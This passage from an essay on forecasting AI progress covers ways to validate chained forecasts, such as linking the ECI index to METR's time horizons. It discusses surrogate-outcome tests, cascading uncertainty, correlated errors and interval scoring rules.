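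Researchers now plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the real outcome across trials, and check whether the first predicts the second. A well-known analysis of colon cancer pooled 18 trials with 20,898 patients. In AI, the equivalent of a treatment is a change in how developers build models, such as the arrival of reasoning models or of a larger model family. A forecaster can check whether each change raised the time horizon by as much as its effect on the ECI implied. This tests conditional independence better than a high R² does, but AI has had only a few such changes. Developers also make several at once, and nobody assigns them at random.

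Climate impact studies often chain four steps: an emissions path, a global climate model, a regional model, and a model of an impact such as crop yields. The range of results usually widens at each step, which researchers call a cascade of uncertainty. To measure how much each step contributes, they run the alternatives at each step in combination and divide the variance among the steps. In a 2013 comparison of 27 wheat models, differences between the crop models accounted for more of the uncertainty than differences between the climate models that supplied their inputs.

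This method is easy to copy. Combining three periods for the ECI trend, two versions of the index and three curves linking it to time horizon would give 18 forecasts, and comparing them would show which choice matters most. But the 18 forecasts would share most of their data. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon work, so the sources were about as diverse as 1.85 separate sources of equal size. If the errors of 26 time horizons had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average would be about as uncertain as the average of three independent measurements.

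### Checking and combining forecasts

A direct forecast of time horizon from release date takes little work, so a forecaster can publish one alongside every chained forecast. If the two disagree, the cause is usually a specific assumption. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, forecast later dates than the simple trend because they expect growth in compute to slow, based on OpenAI's spending projections. A reader who doubts those projections knows which part of the forecast to question.

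Averaging several routes reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings and their errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average is 0.64. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.85, barely better than a single forecast. A high correlation is likely because a new model's own deviation affects every route equally, and *General capability and capabilities generally* suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement artefact.

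When routes disagree about the trend, a forecaster can average the probabilities instead of the central values. Suppose one trend gives 1.7 doublings a year and another gives 2.8, which is 3.4 and 5.6 doublings after two years. The midpoint of 4.5, the kind of compromise Todd chose, is wrong by a factor of about 2.1 whichever trend continues. Giving each trend a probability of one half keeps both outcomes in the forecast, and the forecaster can change the weights as new models are released.

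The forecaster also needs to save the exact data used in the fit, because Epoch AI keeps revising the scores of old models. A usable record includes the date of the ECI table, the version of METR's suite, the rule for choosing frontier models and the code. When a measure changes, the forecaster can use models scored on both versions to convert the old forecast to the new version, and add a link error for the uncertainty in that conversion. Anyone checking the forecast later can then distinguish forecast error from changes in the measure.

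### The objection to wide intervals

After two years, the illustrative chain gave a 90% interval from 27 to 606 hours, even with generous assumptions. Someone planning for AI could fairly call that range unhelpful. Recht objects more broadly that most uncertainty can't be quantified, and that a prediction interval reduces a forecast to a yes-or-no event with a probability attached. For a chained forecast, that probability is valid only if the links between trends continue to hold, and no formula can calculate the chance that they will.

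A forecaster should state the forecast's condition: "if the trend since 2024 continues and the link to time horizon holds". Under that condition, even a wide interval excludes some outcomes. The illustrative interval of 27 to 606 hours excludes the time horizon staying at two hours, and its lower end is more than three full working days. A plan that works at both ends doesn't need a narrower forecast, but if it works at only one end, the width is a reason to pay for better measurements or to decide later.

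A scoring rule can also keep forecasters from widening their intervals merely to be safe. The interval score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. An interval extending one doubling either side of its centre scores 2 if it contains the outcome, while one extending two doublings scores 4. If the outcome lies 1.2 doublings from the centre, the narrow interval scores 6 and the wide one still scores 4. The four-axis index's creators ran a related check on their predictive intervals and found them wider than the data required.

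Scoring is conclusive only with many forecasts. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes has a 17% chance that five intervals in a row contain the outcome, but less than a 0.1% chance that twenty do. Forecasts of benchmark scores and ECI values come due every few weeks, so a forecaster can build up a long enough record quickly, but METR publishes too few time horizons to do the same with those.
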